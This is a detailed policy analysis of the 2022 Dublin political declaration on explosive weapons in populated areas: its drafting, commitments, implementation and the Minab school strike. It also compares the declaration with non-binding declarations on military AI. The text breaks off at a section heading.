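# The 2022 Dublin declaration on explosive weapons in populated areas as a model for non-binding rules on military AI

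## What the Dublin declaration says and how it was agreed

Explosive weapons, such as aircraft bombs, artillery shells, rockets and missiles, injure and destroy mainly through blast and fragments. In a town or city, the blast reaches homes, schools and water mains as well as soldiers. The harm continues after the explosion, since a damaged power line can stop a pumping station and leave a hospital without clean water. The most commonly cited figure is that civilians make up about 90% of the casualties of explosive weapons in populated areas. It comes from Action on Armed Violence, a research and advocacy group, and Davis and Maletta repeat it in *Multilateral regulation of inhumane weapons and other conventional weapons of humanitarian concern*.

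The group works from news reports. In its study of 2011–20, it counted 357,370 people killed or injured in some 29,000 incidents reported by English-language media, so the totals leave out whatever those media missed. Across all settings, 73% of the casualties were civilians. The 90% figure is also used in another sense. Human Rights Watch wrote in 2019 that 90% of civilian casualties had occurred in populated areas, whereas the original figure is the percentage of casualties in populated areas who were civilians.

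More than 80 states adopted the Dublin declaration on 18 November 2022. It is a political declaration, a text in which states make public commitments without creating legal obligations. Such texts are part of soft law, the non-binding written norms that states agree on, which may guide conduct or prepare later law. States that formally associate themselves with a political declaration are called endorsing states rather than parties, the term used for treaties. States have since written non-binding texts on military AI, and the Dublin declaration is a useful precedent because its drafting history is easy to follow.

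The binding law on the subject is international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict. Three of its rules matter most here:

- Distinction: attackers must tell combatants from civilians and military objectives from civilian objects, and may direct attacks only against the military ones.
- Proportionality: they may not attack if the civilian harm they expect would be excessive compared with the military advantage they anticipate.
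- Precaution: they must take all feasible steps to spare civilians, for example in choosing the weapon.

None of these rules forbids explosive weapons as such, and an attack that satisfies all three can still kill civilians.

### The campaign and the consultations

The UN Secretary-General began raising the use of explosive weapons in populated areas in his reports on the protection of civilians in 2009. Human Rights Watch and other NGOs founded the International Network on Explosive Weapons (INEW) in 2011, and in 2018 the UN's disarmament agenda called for a political declaration. The natural forum for new rules was the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty to which states can add protocols on particular weapons. But its parties decide by consensus, and Davis and Maletta describe how a handful of states used this rule to stall most of the convention's agenda. After years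 without progress there, supporters of new commitments went outside the convention, as others had done to get treaties on landmines and cluster munitions.

The reasons they settled for a declaration this time have to be inferred from the record. One is probably that artillery is standard equipment, and the campaign wanted to change how armed forces use such weapons in cities, which is hard to do without those forces. Australia told the March 2021 consultations that the text would need the support of key militaries, according to Acheson's *Report on the March 2021 consultations on a political declaration* (2021). Austria saw the non-binding form as a reason to make the text ambitious. The NGO Article 36's *Talking points for the 10 February 2020 consultation* (2020) advised against restating the law at all, because a partial or inaccurate summary in a non-binding text could weaken existing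 legal obligations.

Ahead of the negotiations Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic studied earlier declarations on armed conflict, among them the Safe Schools Declaration of 2015 and a 2013 declaration on sexual violence in war. They found seven recurring components:

- an introduction that describes the problem
- a general commitment to address it
- practical measures
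- assistance for victims
- laws and policies
- the gathering and sharing of data
- a framework for continued engagement

They recommended all seven. For the general commitment, they wanted states to promise to "stop" using explosive weapons with wide-area effects in populated areas. Such effects reach well beyond the target because of a large blast, poor accuracy or many munitions. The Dublin declaration includes something on each of the seven, but states did not promise to stop using these weapons.

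Ireland took on the drafting after a conference in Vienna in October 2019 and held its first consultation in Geneva on 18 November. Reaching Critical Will's *Process for a political declaration on the use of explosive weapons* lists the later dates. Ireland held a second consultation on 10 February 2020 and circulated a first draft in March, before the pandemic halted the meetings. It issued a revised draft in January 2021 and discussed it online that March. It circulated another in March 2022 and brought delegations back to Geneva in April. By then, Russia's attacks on Ukrainian cities had drawn new attention to the subject. Ireland sent out the final version on 25 May and did not open it to substantive changes. States agreed to it on 17 June 2022.

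Sources differ on how many states adopted the declaration in Dublin. Ireland's Department of Foreign Affairs' *EWIPA Dublin Conference 2022* gives 83, while INEW's *Dublin Conference to Adopt the Political Declaration to Protect Civilians* (2022) gives 82 and lists them by name. Neither explains the difference. INEW may have compiled its list before one last endorsement reached Ireland, but this is a guess.

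The list includes 24 of NATO's then 30 members, among them the United States, the United Kingdom, France and Turkey. Russia, China and Israel are not on it. Ukraine told the conference that it supported the declaration's principles but could endorse it only after the war ended and Ukraine regained its territory.

### What endorsing states commit to

The declaration, whose official title begins *Political Declaration on Strengthening the Protection of Civilians*, has a preamble on the harm explosive weapons cause, a section on existing law and two sections of commitments. Ireland added one sentence to the legal section only in the final draft. In that sentence, in paragraph 2.5, states affirm that there is "no general prohibition against the use of explosive weapons" and that any use must comply with IHL, so the commitments that follow cannot be read as a ban.

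The first group of commitments concerns armed forces. Under paragraph 3.1, states commit to implement national policy and practice on protecting civilians in conflicts where explosive weapons are used in populated areas, and to review, develop or improve it "where necessary". Under paragraph 3.2, they commit to train their forces to apply IHL and the policies and good practices for fighting in populated areas.

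In paragraph 3.3, the core of the text, states say they will ensure that their forces adopt and implement policies and practices "to help avoid civilian harm". These include "restricting or refraining, as appropriate, from" the use of explosive weapons in populated areas where forces may expect it to harm civilians or civilian objects.

Under paragraph 3.4, armed forces will take into account the direct and indirect effects on civilians that they can reasonably foresee when they plan operations and carry out attacks in populated areas. Indirect effects, often called reverberating effects, are later harms that follow from the damage, such as disease after a water plant is destroyed. Forces will also assess the damage afterwards, "to the degree feasible", and identify lessons.

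Four paragraphs in the last section deal with what happens around and after the fighting:

- Data (4.2): states will collect, share and publish disaggregated data on the direct and indirect effects of military operations that involve explosive weapons in populated areas, "where feasible and appropriate".
- Victims (4.5): they will provide, facilitate or support assistance to injured people, survivors, the families of those killed or injured, and affected communities.
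- Review (4.7): they will meet regularly to review implementation and identify any further measures. The UN, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and NGOs may take part.
- Promotion (4.8): they will promote the declaration, try to bring in as many states as possible, and press everyone who fights in a conflict, non-state armed groups included, to keep to its commitments.

How much a qualifier weakens a commitment depends on its place in the sentence. In 3.4, "to the degree feasible" applies to the damage assessments but not to the commitment to consider foreseeable effects. In 4.2, the qualifier comes at the end and covers everything before it, so a state can say that collecting data was not feasible. Ireland's draft of March 2022 was firmer because it qualified only the sharing and publishing of data, not the collection.

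The same draft had states "provide, facilitate and support" help for victims. The final text replaces "and" with "or", so a state can count funding someone else's programme as meeting the commitment. INEW also asked for a separate paragraph on civilian harm tracking, which means that an armed force records and analyses the harm its own operations do. States recognised in the preamble that tracking civilian casualties is important, but they did not commit to doing it.

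### How paragraph 3.3 changed

Ireland's first draft, the *Draft Political Declaration on Strengthening the Protection of Civilians* (2020), already had a paragraph on restricting use (3.3). The wording went through three more versions.

| Version | Verb | Weapons | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2020 | "restricting" | Those with wide-area effects | Effects "extend beyond the immediate area of a military objective" |
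| January 2021 | "restricting" | Those with wide-area effects | Effects "may be expected to extend beyond a military objective" |
| March 2022 | "restricting or refraining from" | All explosive weapons | As in 2021, with "in accordance with International Humanitarian Law" added |
| Final text | "restricting or refraining, as appropriate, from" | All explosive weapons | Use "may be expected to cause harm to civilians or civilian objects" |

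Throughout these changes the ICRC pressed for another verb, "avoid", and wanted it tied to weapons with wide-area effects. Acheson records that in March 2021 INEW wanted a stronger commitment, to "stop" or "end" the use of such weapons in populated areas. By March 2022 INEW too was asking for "avoid", which is less than an absolute ban. Under the policy set out in ICRC (2020), armed forces should not use such weapons in populated areas unless they first take enough measures to limit the wide-area effects and the resulting risk to civilians. The remaining risk would have to be acceptable on humanitarian as well as legal grounds. This amounts to a presumption against use, which a commander can overcome by showing what he has done to reduce the danger. The ICRC argued for this policy because these weapons, when used in a city, are likely to strike military targets and civilians without distinction.

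France, Germany and the United Kingdom took the opposite view in a joint paper, *EWIPA*. They argued that existing IHL is sufficient and that harm to civilians would fall if everyone respected it. They wanted the declaration to distinguish legitimate use of explosive weapons from indiscriminate use, and to avoid implying that all use in populated areas is unlawful. They also argued that failing to use legitimate force can have serious humanitarian costs, for instance by prolonging grave abuses. The United States went further in 2021 and said that weapons with wide-area effects could sometimes be the best means of minimising civilian casualties.

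INEW answered that indiscriminate attacks are already illegal, so a declaration confined to them would only remind states of the law. It also said that civilians die in strikes that the attackers consider lawful. The ICRC added that it is unclear how states interpret and apply the rules to explosive weapons in populated areas. The disagreement is about how much of the harm comes from lawful attacks. Outsiders cannot easily settle this, because the forces that carry out the strikes are usually the first to judge whether they were lawful. The three governments are right that better compliance would save many lives, but that does not mean compliance would be enough. Their own paper supports a good deal of practical work on doctrine, targeting procedures and training that goes beyond restating the rules.

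In March 2021, France proposed that forces refrain from using explosive weapons when the expected civilian harm would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". This is the proportionality rule, which armed forces already had to follow. If Ireland had accepted the proposal, the declaration's central commitment would have added nothing to their existing obligations.

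Ireland did not accept it, and the final text sets a lower threshold. The commitment applies when forces may expect any harm to civilians, excessive or not, and it covers every explosive weapon. Ireland also removed the phrase "in accordance with International Humanitarian Law". INEW had asked for this in April 2022, arguing that the paragraph was a policy commitment (INEW, 2022). If the phrase had stayed, a state could have argued more easily that it had promised only lawful use.

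However, INEW did not get its two main requests. The final text kept "restricting or refraining" instead of "avoid", and it did not restore "wide area effects", although the preamble lists explosive power, accuracy and the number of munitions as factors that raise the risk. Ireland also inserted "as appropriate", and added "help" before "avoid civilian harm". As a result, the commitment applies in more situations than it did in the early drafts, but its requirements are less definite.

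Governments and campaigners came away with different readings. INEW's *Adoption of explosive weapons declaration to mark major milestone* took "refrain" to apply to weapons with wide-area effects and "restrict" to all other explosive weapons, and Palestine read it the same way. Other delegations disagreed at the June 2022 meeting, on which Varella (2022), in *States agree to final text of political declaration*, reported:

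- Chile and Mexico wanted states to implement 3.3 as a clear commitment to avoid explosive weapons with wide-area effects.
- Australia saw a non-exhaustive set of options, with no presumptive ban.
- The United States called it an important policy commitment, but no legal principle, no emerging customary rule and no assumption against use.
- Israel held that states have discretion over whether to restrict or refrain.

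The wording does not settle this. It does not assign "refrain" to one class of weapons and "restrict" to another, so INEW's reading depends on the risk factors in the preamble. Press and campaign summaries have gone too far in the same direction. For example, the subtitle of Human Rights Watch's *Landmark Global Declaration on Explosive Weapons* (2022) describes countries as pledging to avoid use in populated areas, although 3.3 refers to avoiding civilian harm. The Australian reading also has a weakness, because states promise to adopt policies that help avoid harm "including by" restricting or refraining from use. On the most natural reading, a state that places neither limit on its forces' use of explosive weapons in cities has not done what it promised.

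### A hypothetical case

A hypothetical case shows where the declaration goes beyond what the law requires. Suppose a mortar team is firing from a yard 40 metres from a water pumping station, in a town where people still live. The station supplies a hospital and several thousand households. A commander has unguided artillery within range, but its shells often land 100 metres or more from the aim point.

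Under existing IHL, the commander may aim only at the mortar, because it is a military objective and the station is a civilian object. He must also consider whether guns this inaccurate can be directed at the mortar at all. If they cannot, the attack is indiscriminate and unlawful. He must weigh the expected deaths, injuries and damage against the advantage of silencing the mortar. And he must take feasible precautions, which might include using a guided weapon, firing from a different angle or waiting until people have left.

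The law leaves open whether the proportionality assessment must include illness at the hospital a week after the pumps stop. Israel objected to the term "reverberating effects" in 2021, partly because it expected others to use the term to argue that all such effects count. Norway, by contrast, said it already considered indirect effects in its operational decisions.

The declaration adds most before the commander sees the target. If his state has endorsed it, his forces should have a policy on explosive weapons in populated areas and should have trained him in it. States remain free to decide what the policy contains. A policy might require a senior officer's approval to use unguided artillery in a town, or forbid its use there unless no other weapon is available. Under 3.4 his planners should consider the loss of the water supply if it is reasonably foreseeable, as it is here, whatever their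 lawyers conclude about proportionality. After an attack they should assess the damage to the pumps if they can. The state should publish data on the effects where feasible and support aid for the people who were hurt.

The commander may still conclude that he can lawfully fire. Under the policy the ICRC wanted, he could not fire until he had reduced the risk from inaccurate shells to an acceptable level. INEW would reach much the same result from the final text, because INEW reads "refrain" as covering weapons this inaccurate. The American or Australian reading would require only that his forces have a genuine policy on such attacks and that he follow it, even if the policy let him fire.

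## How the commitments are meant to change military practice, and what has happened

The commander in the hypothetical case will act differently only if his government has turned the declaration into orders and training. No court or inspectorate checks whether it has. Supporters count on five weaker means of influence: national policy and doctrine, exchanges between armed forces, data on harm, review meetings and public pressure.

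Most of the evidence on these channels comes from the campaign itself. In February 2024 INEW and the Explosive Weapons Monitor, which does research for it, surveyed the 84 states that had endorsed the declaration by then. Only 17 replied. According to *The Political Declaration on Explosive Weapons* (Nadesan, 2024), almost all of them had circulated it and named an official to handle it. But they reported few activities tied to its specific commitments, and many pointed to existing policies for complying with IHL.

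The Monitor ran another survey in 2025 and received 32 replies from 89 endorsing states. In *An Assessment of Implementation of the Political Declaration on Explosive Weapons*, Boillot (2025) analysed the replies together with some states' statements at meetings. Nearly all the respondents had a contact point, often in the foreign ministry, but only a couple had a national plan or a dedicated working group. Most endorsing states were still reviewing their laws and doctrine and had not yet changed them.

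The most recent overview is the *Baseline Study* (2026), which Article 36 wrote with Airwars, which monitors civilian harm from military action. It combines the 2025 replies with published doctrine, workshop presentations and interviews with practitioners. The two reports share so much material that their agreement is not independent confirmation.

All this research relies heavily on governments' own accounts, and some of the policies they cite are not public. States that did not reply have probably done less than those that did, though nobody has checked. The researchers also have a stake in the result. Boillot directs Article 36, which campaigns for the declaration, and Austria, Ireland, Norway and the EU helped to fund the 2025 analysis. Still, the analysis's main conclusion is that states have done too little, which a campaign would not invent to make its declaration look successful.

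### National policy and doctrine

The best-documented change is in Switzerland. It pledged at an international Red Cross conference that its forces would not use explosive weapons with wide-area effects in populated areas unless they had taken sufficient measures to reduce those effects and the harm to civilians. The pledge is close to the rule that the ICRC failed to get into paragraph 3.3. The Swiss armed forces then updated their regulations for the 81mm mortar to match the pledge.

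Under New Zealand's updated export controls, officials consider the declaration when they assess a proposed arms sale, so it can affect weapons that New Zealand's own forces will never use. Austria's defence ministry has adopted an implementation plan and is drafting a policy on explosive weapons in populated areas. Boillot also lists Bosnia and Herzegovina, which restricts heavy explosive munitions in urban areas, and Ecuador, which has told its forces to avoid using explosive weapons in populated areas.

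It is harder to say how much of this the declaration caused. The Netherlands no longer uses unguided aerial bombs, and the surveys count this as implementation. But the wider Dutch reforms followed a 2015 air strike on a munitions factory in Hawija, Iraq, that killed more than 80 civilians. Dutch planners had assumed the factory stood in a purely industrial district, but people lived among the workshops. The political fallout from Hawija might well have produced the same reforms without a declaration. Switzerland had been considering the effects of explosive weapons in populated areas in its weapons reviews since 2018, four years before the declaration.

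Many other states have changed little because they believe they already comply. Article 36 and Airwars found that governments sometimes use existing IHL and civilian-protection policies to justify a "business as usual" approach. Japan told the Monitor that its laws were sufficient and needed no further review. France, which had argued during the negotiations that existing law was enough, cites its 2022 manual on the law of military operations as its main policy. The United States considers that its practice already reflects the declaration.

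Such answers are not always evasive, since a state may already have good rules and paragraph 3.1 calls for improvements only "where necessary". But the policies states cite often do not specifically address explosive weapons in populated areas, so outsiders cannot easily tell a state with adequate rules from one that has done nothing.

Foreign ministries negotiated the declaration and still lead the work on it, but defence ministries and military headquarters write the targeting rules. Some states complained that terms such as "wide-area effects" do not match the vocabulary their armed forces use. A gunner cannot apply these terms until someone translates them into specific rules, such as a minimum distance from a hospital for each type of shell.

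### Exchange between armed forces

Paragraph 4.1 commits states to exchanging technical and tactical expertise and developing good practice together. Officers from many endorsing states met in Vienna for a first workshop. Austria and the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs organised a second in Geneva on 23–24 April 2026. Article 36 and Airwars prepared the baseline study for the Geneva workshop.

Much of the material for the Geneva workshop is practical. It covers, for example, the standard methods armed forces use to estimate collateral damage before a strike. These may understate the danger in built-up areas, where buildings reflect and channel the blast and broken glass adds to the fragments. Article 36 and Airwars recommend bringing in engineers and water specialists, who know what else will fail when a pipe or substation is hit.

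Regional meetings have reached states with less capacity to do this alone. Article 36's *Report on the Africa Regional Workshop on Strengthening the Protection of Civilians* (2026) records that Nigeria described its air force's Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan at a workshop in Accra in April 2026. The Pentagon had published a plan with the same title in August 2022, three months before the Dublin declaration. Armed forces evidently adopt methods from one another, and the declaration is only one of the ways this happens.

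Little is known about what officers do with the material afterwards. Published accounts describe who attended the workshops and what they discussed, but rarely trace a change in a country's rules to a particular workshop. The workshops have a clearer record of recruiting new endorsers. Lesotho, for example, joined after a regional meeting in Johannesburg in February 2025.

### Data on harm

States promised to collect and publish data where "feasible and appropriate", but few have done much of this. According to Article 36 and Airwars, no state proactively and consistently tracks allegations of civilian harm across all its theatres of operation. Many have no team to review reports from outside, often because they assume that their operations do not harm civilians, which they cannot know without examining the allegations.

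The declaration had little influence on the three most developed systems. New Zealand's order on civilian harm, which requires central records and annual public reporting, dates from January 2021. The American system grew out of the Pentagon's 2022 plan, and the Dutch database followed the Hawija strike. Boillot adds that data from the American system, the most elaborate of the three, had not led to any restriction on explosive weapons in populated areas, which was the change the campaign wanted most.

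This gap weakens the other channels too. Without official records of which weapon an armed force used, where and with what result, other governments have little to examine at a review meeting. NGOs and journalists recover what information they can from news reports and videos.

### Review meetings and membership

The first follow-up conference was held in Oslo in April 2024. Nadesan wrote that only a few states spoke directly about their progress. Afterwards Costa Rica, Ireland and Norway, which coordinate the process, recommended that states share regular updates, including through the surveys. Reporting remains voluntary, and most endorsing states did not answer the next survey.

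The second conference met in San José, Costa Rica, on 19–20 November 2025. It ended with a renewed collective commitment to turn the promises into military and humanitarian action, according to SIPRI's *Conventional arms control and the regulation of inhumane weapons*. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements of the Second International Conference of the EWIPA Declaration* (2025) lists general-debate statements from Australia, France, Germany and the United Kingdom, among others, but none from the United States, though American officials may have attended without making one. The next conference is due in 2027.

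Honduras and Thailand endorsed the declaration around the time of the San José meeting, bringing the total to 90, according to SIPRI. Nigeria followed, and an Austrian ambassador speaking in Accra in April 2026 put the total at 91. The other states that have joined since Dublin are Jordan, Kosovo, Lesotho, Montenegro and North Macedonia. Ghana said in Accra that it would endorse the declaration as soon as it could, and Mozambique was considering doing so.

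None of the new endorsing states is a major military power. Russia, China, India, Iran, Israel and Ukraine have not endorsed the declaration, so peer review cannot directly influence several of the armed forces that are bombing and shelling towns on the largest scale.

### Public pressure

Campaigners can use the declaration to compare a government's conduct with its written promise. The Explosive Weapons Monitor names endorsing states whose forces it links to civilian harm from explosive weapons. It named five for 2024 and eight for 2025: Cambodia, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria, South Korea, Somalia, Turkey and the United States. Humanity & Inclusion, an aid organisation active in the campaign, noted that the number of countries in which endorsing states caused such harm rose from five to 13.

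These counts do not by themselves show that states broke their commitments. Nigeria endorsed the declaration only after the San José conference, so most or all of its 2025 incidents came before its endorsement. And on the American or Australian reading of paragraph 3.3, a state meets its commitment if it has a policy and follows it, even if civilians are harmed.

Campaigners also want endorsing states to press governments outside the declaration. Before the San José conference, Reaching Critical Will circulated a briefing paper for endorsers on Israel's use of explosive weapons in Gaza. Boillot urged all endorsing states to criticise harmful practices more actively, which suggests that many had been reluctant. Endorsing states often have alliances or arms sales to protect, and the declaration sets no penalty for staying silent.

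### What the harm figures can show

The Monitor recorded more than 22,600 civilian deaths from explosive weapons in 2025, 21% fewer than in 2024. But recorded incidents in which explosive weapons hit schools or killed teachers or students rose by 64% in 2025. The Monitor describes a pattern of elevated harm from 2023 to 2025.

These totals depend mostly on a few wars, so they are not evidence that the declaration has failed or succeeded. The Explosive Weapons Monitor attributes 56% of the civilian deaths in 2025 to Israeli forces, and Israel never endorsed the declaration. The Monitor attributes the fall in deaths that year largely to ceasefires in Palestine and Lebanon.

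To find out whether the declaration has saved lives, a researcher would have to estimate how endorsing states would have fought without it. Comparing them with states that have not endorsed it does not work well, because governments that already avoid shelling towns are more likely to endorse. A better study would follow one armed force before and after it changed its rules, comparing the weapons it used in towns and the civilians killed per strike in fighting of similar intensity. Most states do not collect or publish the data this would require. The force would also have to be fighting a war, and Switzerland and Austria, which have done some of the most specific work on their rules, are not at war.

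### The Minab school strike

The United States has endorsed the declaration and is at war, so its conduct is a harder test. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, at least one American missile hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. OPB's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) reported at least 165 civilians killed. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died. The Explosive Weapons Monitor still listed the United States as an endorsing state in June 2026.

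What is known about the cause comes mainly from officials who spoke to reporters:

- **March:** President Trump blamed Iran, as The Intercept (2026) reported. A preliminary military assessment found the United States at fault, and the Pentagon opened a formal investigation. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argued that the reported use of outdated targeting data showed a failure to take all feasible precautions.
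- **April:** Investigators submitted their findings to Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East. An official quoted by KEYT said the command needed to look further because the failures went back years.
- **July:** The administration had still neither directly accepted blame nor formally released the findings, according to the Associated Press (2026). Members of Congress demanded their release.
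- **September:** Bloomberg reported on the unreleased review. In the summary by Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, the contributing causes were flawed intelligence, old satellite imagery, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI.
- **October:** The Pentagon planned to withhold the report until after the midterm elections on 3 November, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), which relayed another Bloomberg story. It does not appear to have published the report since.

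Planners apparently believed that the whole site was an Iranian naval base. Early evidence suggests that their maps did not show the school that now occupied part of it, behind partition walls. If so, paragraph 3.3 would have done little by itself, because it applies when forces may expect to harm civilians, and these planners did not. The strike also used a Tomahawk, which is a guided missile, whereas INEW worries most about inaccurate, wide-area fire. The commitments on civilian-protection policy, training and foreseeable effects matter more here. Up-to-date information about the site would have made the danger to the children foreseeable.

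The United States built a Pentagon programme to reduce civilian harm and then cut it back. In 2024 it told the Monitor that the programme was part of how it met the declaration. ProPublica reported that the Pentagon forced out one of the programme's senior advisers in spring 2025 and that the civilian-protection mission was dissolved under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. When the war began, Central Command had one person assigned to reducing civilian casualties, according to NPR reporting cited by Schwartz in *Inquiry blames US for deadly strike on Iran school*. The November 2025 assessment still called the American framework the most advanced, because the United States had not answered the 2025 survey and Boillot had used its 2024 reply.

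Cutting the programme is hard to reconcile with a commitment to review and improve policy on protecting civilians, though a full staff might still have missed the error, given how far back the failures reportedly went. The formal investigation is consistent with the promise to assess damage and identify lessons, but the US military also investigated such strikes before it endorsed the declaration. The Pentagon can say that releasing the findings was not yet "appropriate", and no body exists to rule on whether that is true. Members of Congress can call witnesses and withhold money, but the other endorsing states can only ask the Pentagon to publish.

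## Non-binding texts on military AI compared with the Dublin declaration

The Minab strike is relevant to the debates about explosive weapons in towns and about military AI. Governments have mostly held these debates in separate meetings and written separate texts. There appears to be no prominent proposal to use the Dublin declaration as a model for rules on AI, though a diplomat from Ireland, Austria or Costa Rica, which have all hosted meetings on explosive weapons, may have drawn the parallel in a statement.

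Organisations that work on both explosive weapons and military AI have had aims other than using the declaration as a model. Human Rights Watch's *Alternative Processes for Negotiating a Killer Robots Treaty* (2022), published eight days before the Dublin conference, called for a treaty on autonomous weapons, which select targets and apply force to them without human intervention. Article 36 campaigned for the Dublin declaration but did not mention it in its 2024 statement on autonomous weapons at the CCW, *No reason to delay negotiations* (Minor, 2024). *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) comes closer to linking the two subjects, suggesting that whether an autonomous weapon is explosive may matter for rules on fighting in cities. The comparison below and the draft clauses after it are original and do not represent any cited author's view.

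### Five texts on military AI

The United States proposed its own declaration in The Hague in February 2023, at the first international summit on military AI. The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* contains ten measures, most of them about how armed forces build, test and supervise AI. For example, it calls for defence personnel to be able to audit a system's data and design methods, and for operators to have enough training to resist automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. It also calls for forces to test systems throughout their life cycle and be able to switch off any that behave in unintended ways.

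The ten measures are worded as things states "should" do, but in a closing list the endorsing states say they "will" implement them. They also commit to releasing "appropriate information" about how they do so, a commitment the Dublin declaration lacks. They do not promise to restrict any use of AI or to publish data on harm. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of NGOs that wants a treaty, objected at the launch that the text allowed autonomous weapons "absent lines of acceptability", as Gizmodo reported.

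Three more texts come from REAIM, the series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain. The Netherlands and South Korea hosted the first summit in The Hague, and it produced the Call to Action. About 60 states supported it, including the United States and China. According to IET's *Global summit calls for responsible use of AI in the military*, these states said they would develop and use military AI in line with their international legal obligations and without undermining international security. Lawfare noted that the Call to Action was broader than the long-running talks on autonomous weapons, which cover only a fraction of AI's military applications.

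The Seoul Blueprint for Action followed in September 2024. Nearly 100 countries took part in the summit and about 60 endorsed the Blueprint, but China did not. The Blueprint, published as REAIM's *Responsible AI in the Military Domain*, covers safeguards against malfunction and bias, and "appropriate human involvement", including human judgement and control over the use of force. Its most specific limit concerns nuclear weapons. AFP's *Humans not AI should control nuclear weapons* (2024) reported that states called it essential to keep human control and involvement in all actions concerning the use of these weapons.

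The Blueprint lost some support over that sentence. In five regional consultations on REAIM that the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) held in 2025, several Latin American and Caribbean states worried that the language on nuclear weapons could make such weapons look legitimate. *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* (Afina, 2026) summarises the consultations.

At the third summit, in A Coruña in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present signed a text of 20 principles, according to Free Press Journal's *US, China Skip Joint AI Warfare Pledge As Global Divide Deepens*. Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs now lists 45 endorsers in *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), including Ukraine, which has not endorsed the Dublin declaration. The United States has endorsed the Dublin declaration but not the A Coruña text.

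The opening paragraph of REAIM (2026) says that military AI can improve the protection of civilians and support better decisions, then turns to the risks. The Dublin declaration opens with the risks to civilians. States went to Dublin to reduce a harm they had already recognised, whereas many of the states at REAIM want to adopt military AI and need to agree on how to do so responsibly.

The newest text, the Declaration on Preserving Humanity in War, is only partly about AI. A conference in Jordan adopted it on 7 December 2026. According to the ICRC's *Declaration on Preserving Humanity in War* (2026), it was made on behalf of all 133 states that have joined an initiative to strengthen political commitment to IHL. Six states, including China and France, launched the initiative with the ICRC. Reuters' *More than 100 states sign declaration to uphold rules of war* (2026) noted that Israel and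 Myanmar are not among the 133.

Under the declaration, as paraphrased in Xinhua's *High-level conference in Jordan adopts declaration on upholding laws of war* (2026), military uses of AI must remain under human, not machine, control, and states commit to a "human-centered approach" to developing and using the technology. This wording leaves open what counts as control, so an officer who approves a hundred targets after looking at each for a few seconds could claim to be in control.

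The same declaration includes a pledge, not made in Dublin, that states will review and adjust their support for warring parties according to how well those parties comply with IHL. If states kept this pledge, it could affect armed forces whose governments have signed none of these texts. The declaration also identifies the main problem as implementation rather than a lack of legal protection. France, Germany and the United Kingdom made a similar argument about explosive weapons.

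The CCW's parties agreed on another non-binding text in September 2026, according to The News International's *128 countries agree on framework for global rules on autonomous weapons* (2026), but that text is part of the talks on a possible treaty.

### How they compare

In this table, "none reported" means that published accounts of a text mention no such commitment.

| | Dublin (2022) | US-led declaration (2023) | Call to Action (2023) | Seoul Blueprint (2024) | A Coruña text (2026) | Jordan declaration (2026) |
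|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Led by | Ireland | United States | Netherlands, South Korea | South Korea | Spain | Jordan, Brazil, China, France, Kazakhstan, South Africa, with the ICRC |
| Role of NGOs | Campaigned for it; joined consultations; may attend reviews | No role in the text; Stop Killer Robots opposed it | Civil society joins REAIM discussions | As for the Call to Action | As for the Call to Action | None reported |
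| Endorsing states | 91 by April 2026 | More than 50 | About 60 | About 60 | 35, later 45 | 133 |
| Major powers in | US, UK, France | US, UK, France | US, China | US | UK, France | China, France |
| Notable absentees | Russia, China, India, Israel | Russia, China | Russia | Russia, China | US, China, Russia, India | Israel, Myanmar |
| Limit on use | Restrict or refrain, as appropriate, where civilian harm is expected | None | None reported | Human control over nuclear weapons use | Human responsibility for AI-powered weapons | Human, not machine, control |
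| Data on harm | Collect and publish where feasible and appropriate | None | None reported | None reported | None reported | None reported for AI |
| Review | Regular meetings on implementation | "Continued discussions" among endorsing states | Later summits | Further discussions; later summit | None reported | Continued cooperation |

The largest gap is in the data row. Endorsing states have done little to meet Dublin's commitment on data, but the commitment at least gives campaigners something to ask for. A government that has endorsed the US-led declaration can meet its terms in full without saying how many people its AI-assisted strikes have killed.

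The AI clause with the most supporters is also one of the least specific, but states do not always favor the text that demands least of them. The Dublin declaration's commitments go further than those in any of the AI texts in the table, as far as the contents of those texts are known, and it has about twice as many endorsers as the A Coruña text.

Procedure explains some of the difference. A few states said in the UNIDIR consultations that they had first seen the Seoul Blueprint at the summit, and others said that several ministries had to approve an endorsement. In the Dublin process, governments had five months between agreeing on the text and adopting it, which gave them time to get approval at home. REAIM's hosts could copy this timetable without changing the substance of their texts.

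Some governments had no national policy on military AI and did not want to endorse an international text before they had one. Others objected to holding the talks outside the UN, or saw REAIM as Western-led. The Dublin process also took place outside the UN's formal negotiating bodies, but every participating state already had an army, or neighbours with one, and was familiar with the effects of artillery.

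Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* relays two explanations from a commentator named Jin for why the two countries stayed out of the A Coruña text. The first is that military AI is so secret that compliance would be hard to verify, so each side fears the other would cheat. The second is that both saw the principles as too general to deal with real risks. These are an outsider's inferences about motive, and they only partly fit China's later behaviour. Ten months afterwards, China sponsored a declaration with an even more general AI clause. One possible reason is that the Jordan clause, as reported, does not call for anyone to disclose how a system works.

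There is some evidence that the REAIM texts have had an effect. Participants told UNIDIR that the Call to Action and the Blueprint had informed national strategies and legal reviews of new weapons. Many of the African strategies date from 2024 and 2025, and participants attributed this to the 2024 consultations. The timing is consistent with that explanation, but governments elsewhere were also writing AI strategies in those years. South Korea and Spain, which both hosted REAIM summits, paid for the study. Afina still records complaints similar to those made about the Dublin declaration, mainly that states may implement a non-binding text unevenly and at their own discretion.

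### Strikes that the Dublin declaration already covers

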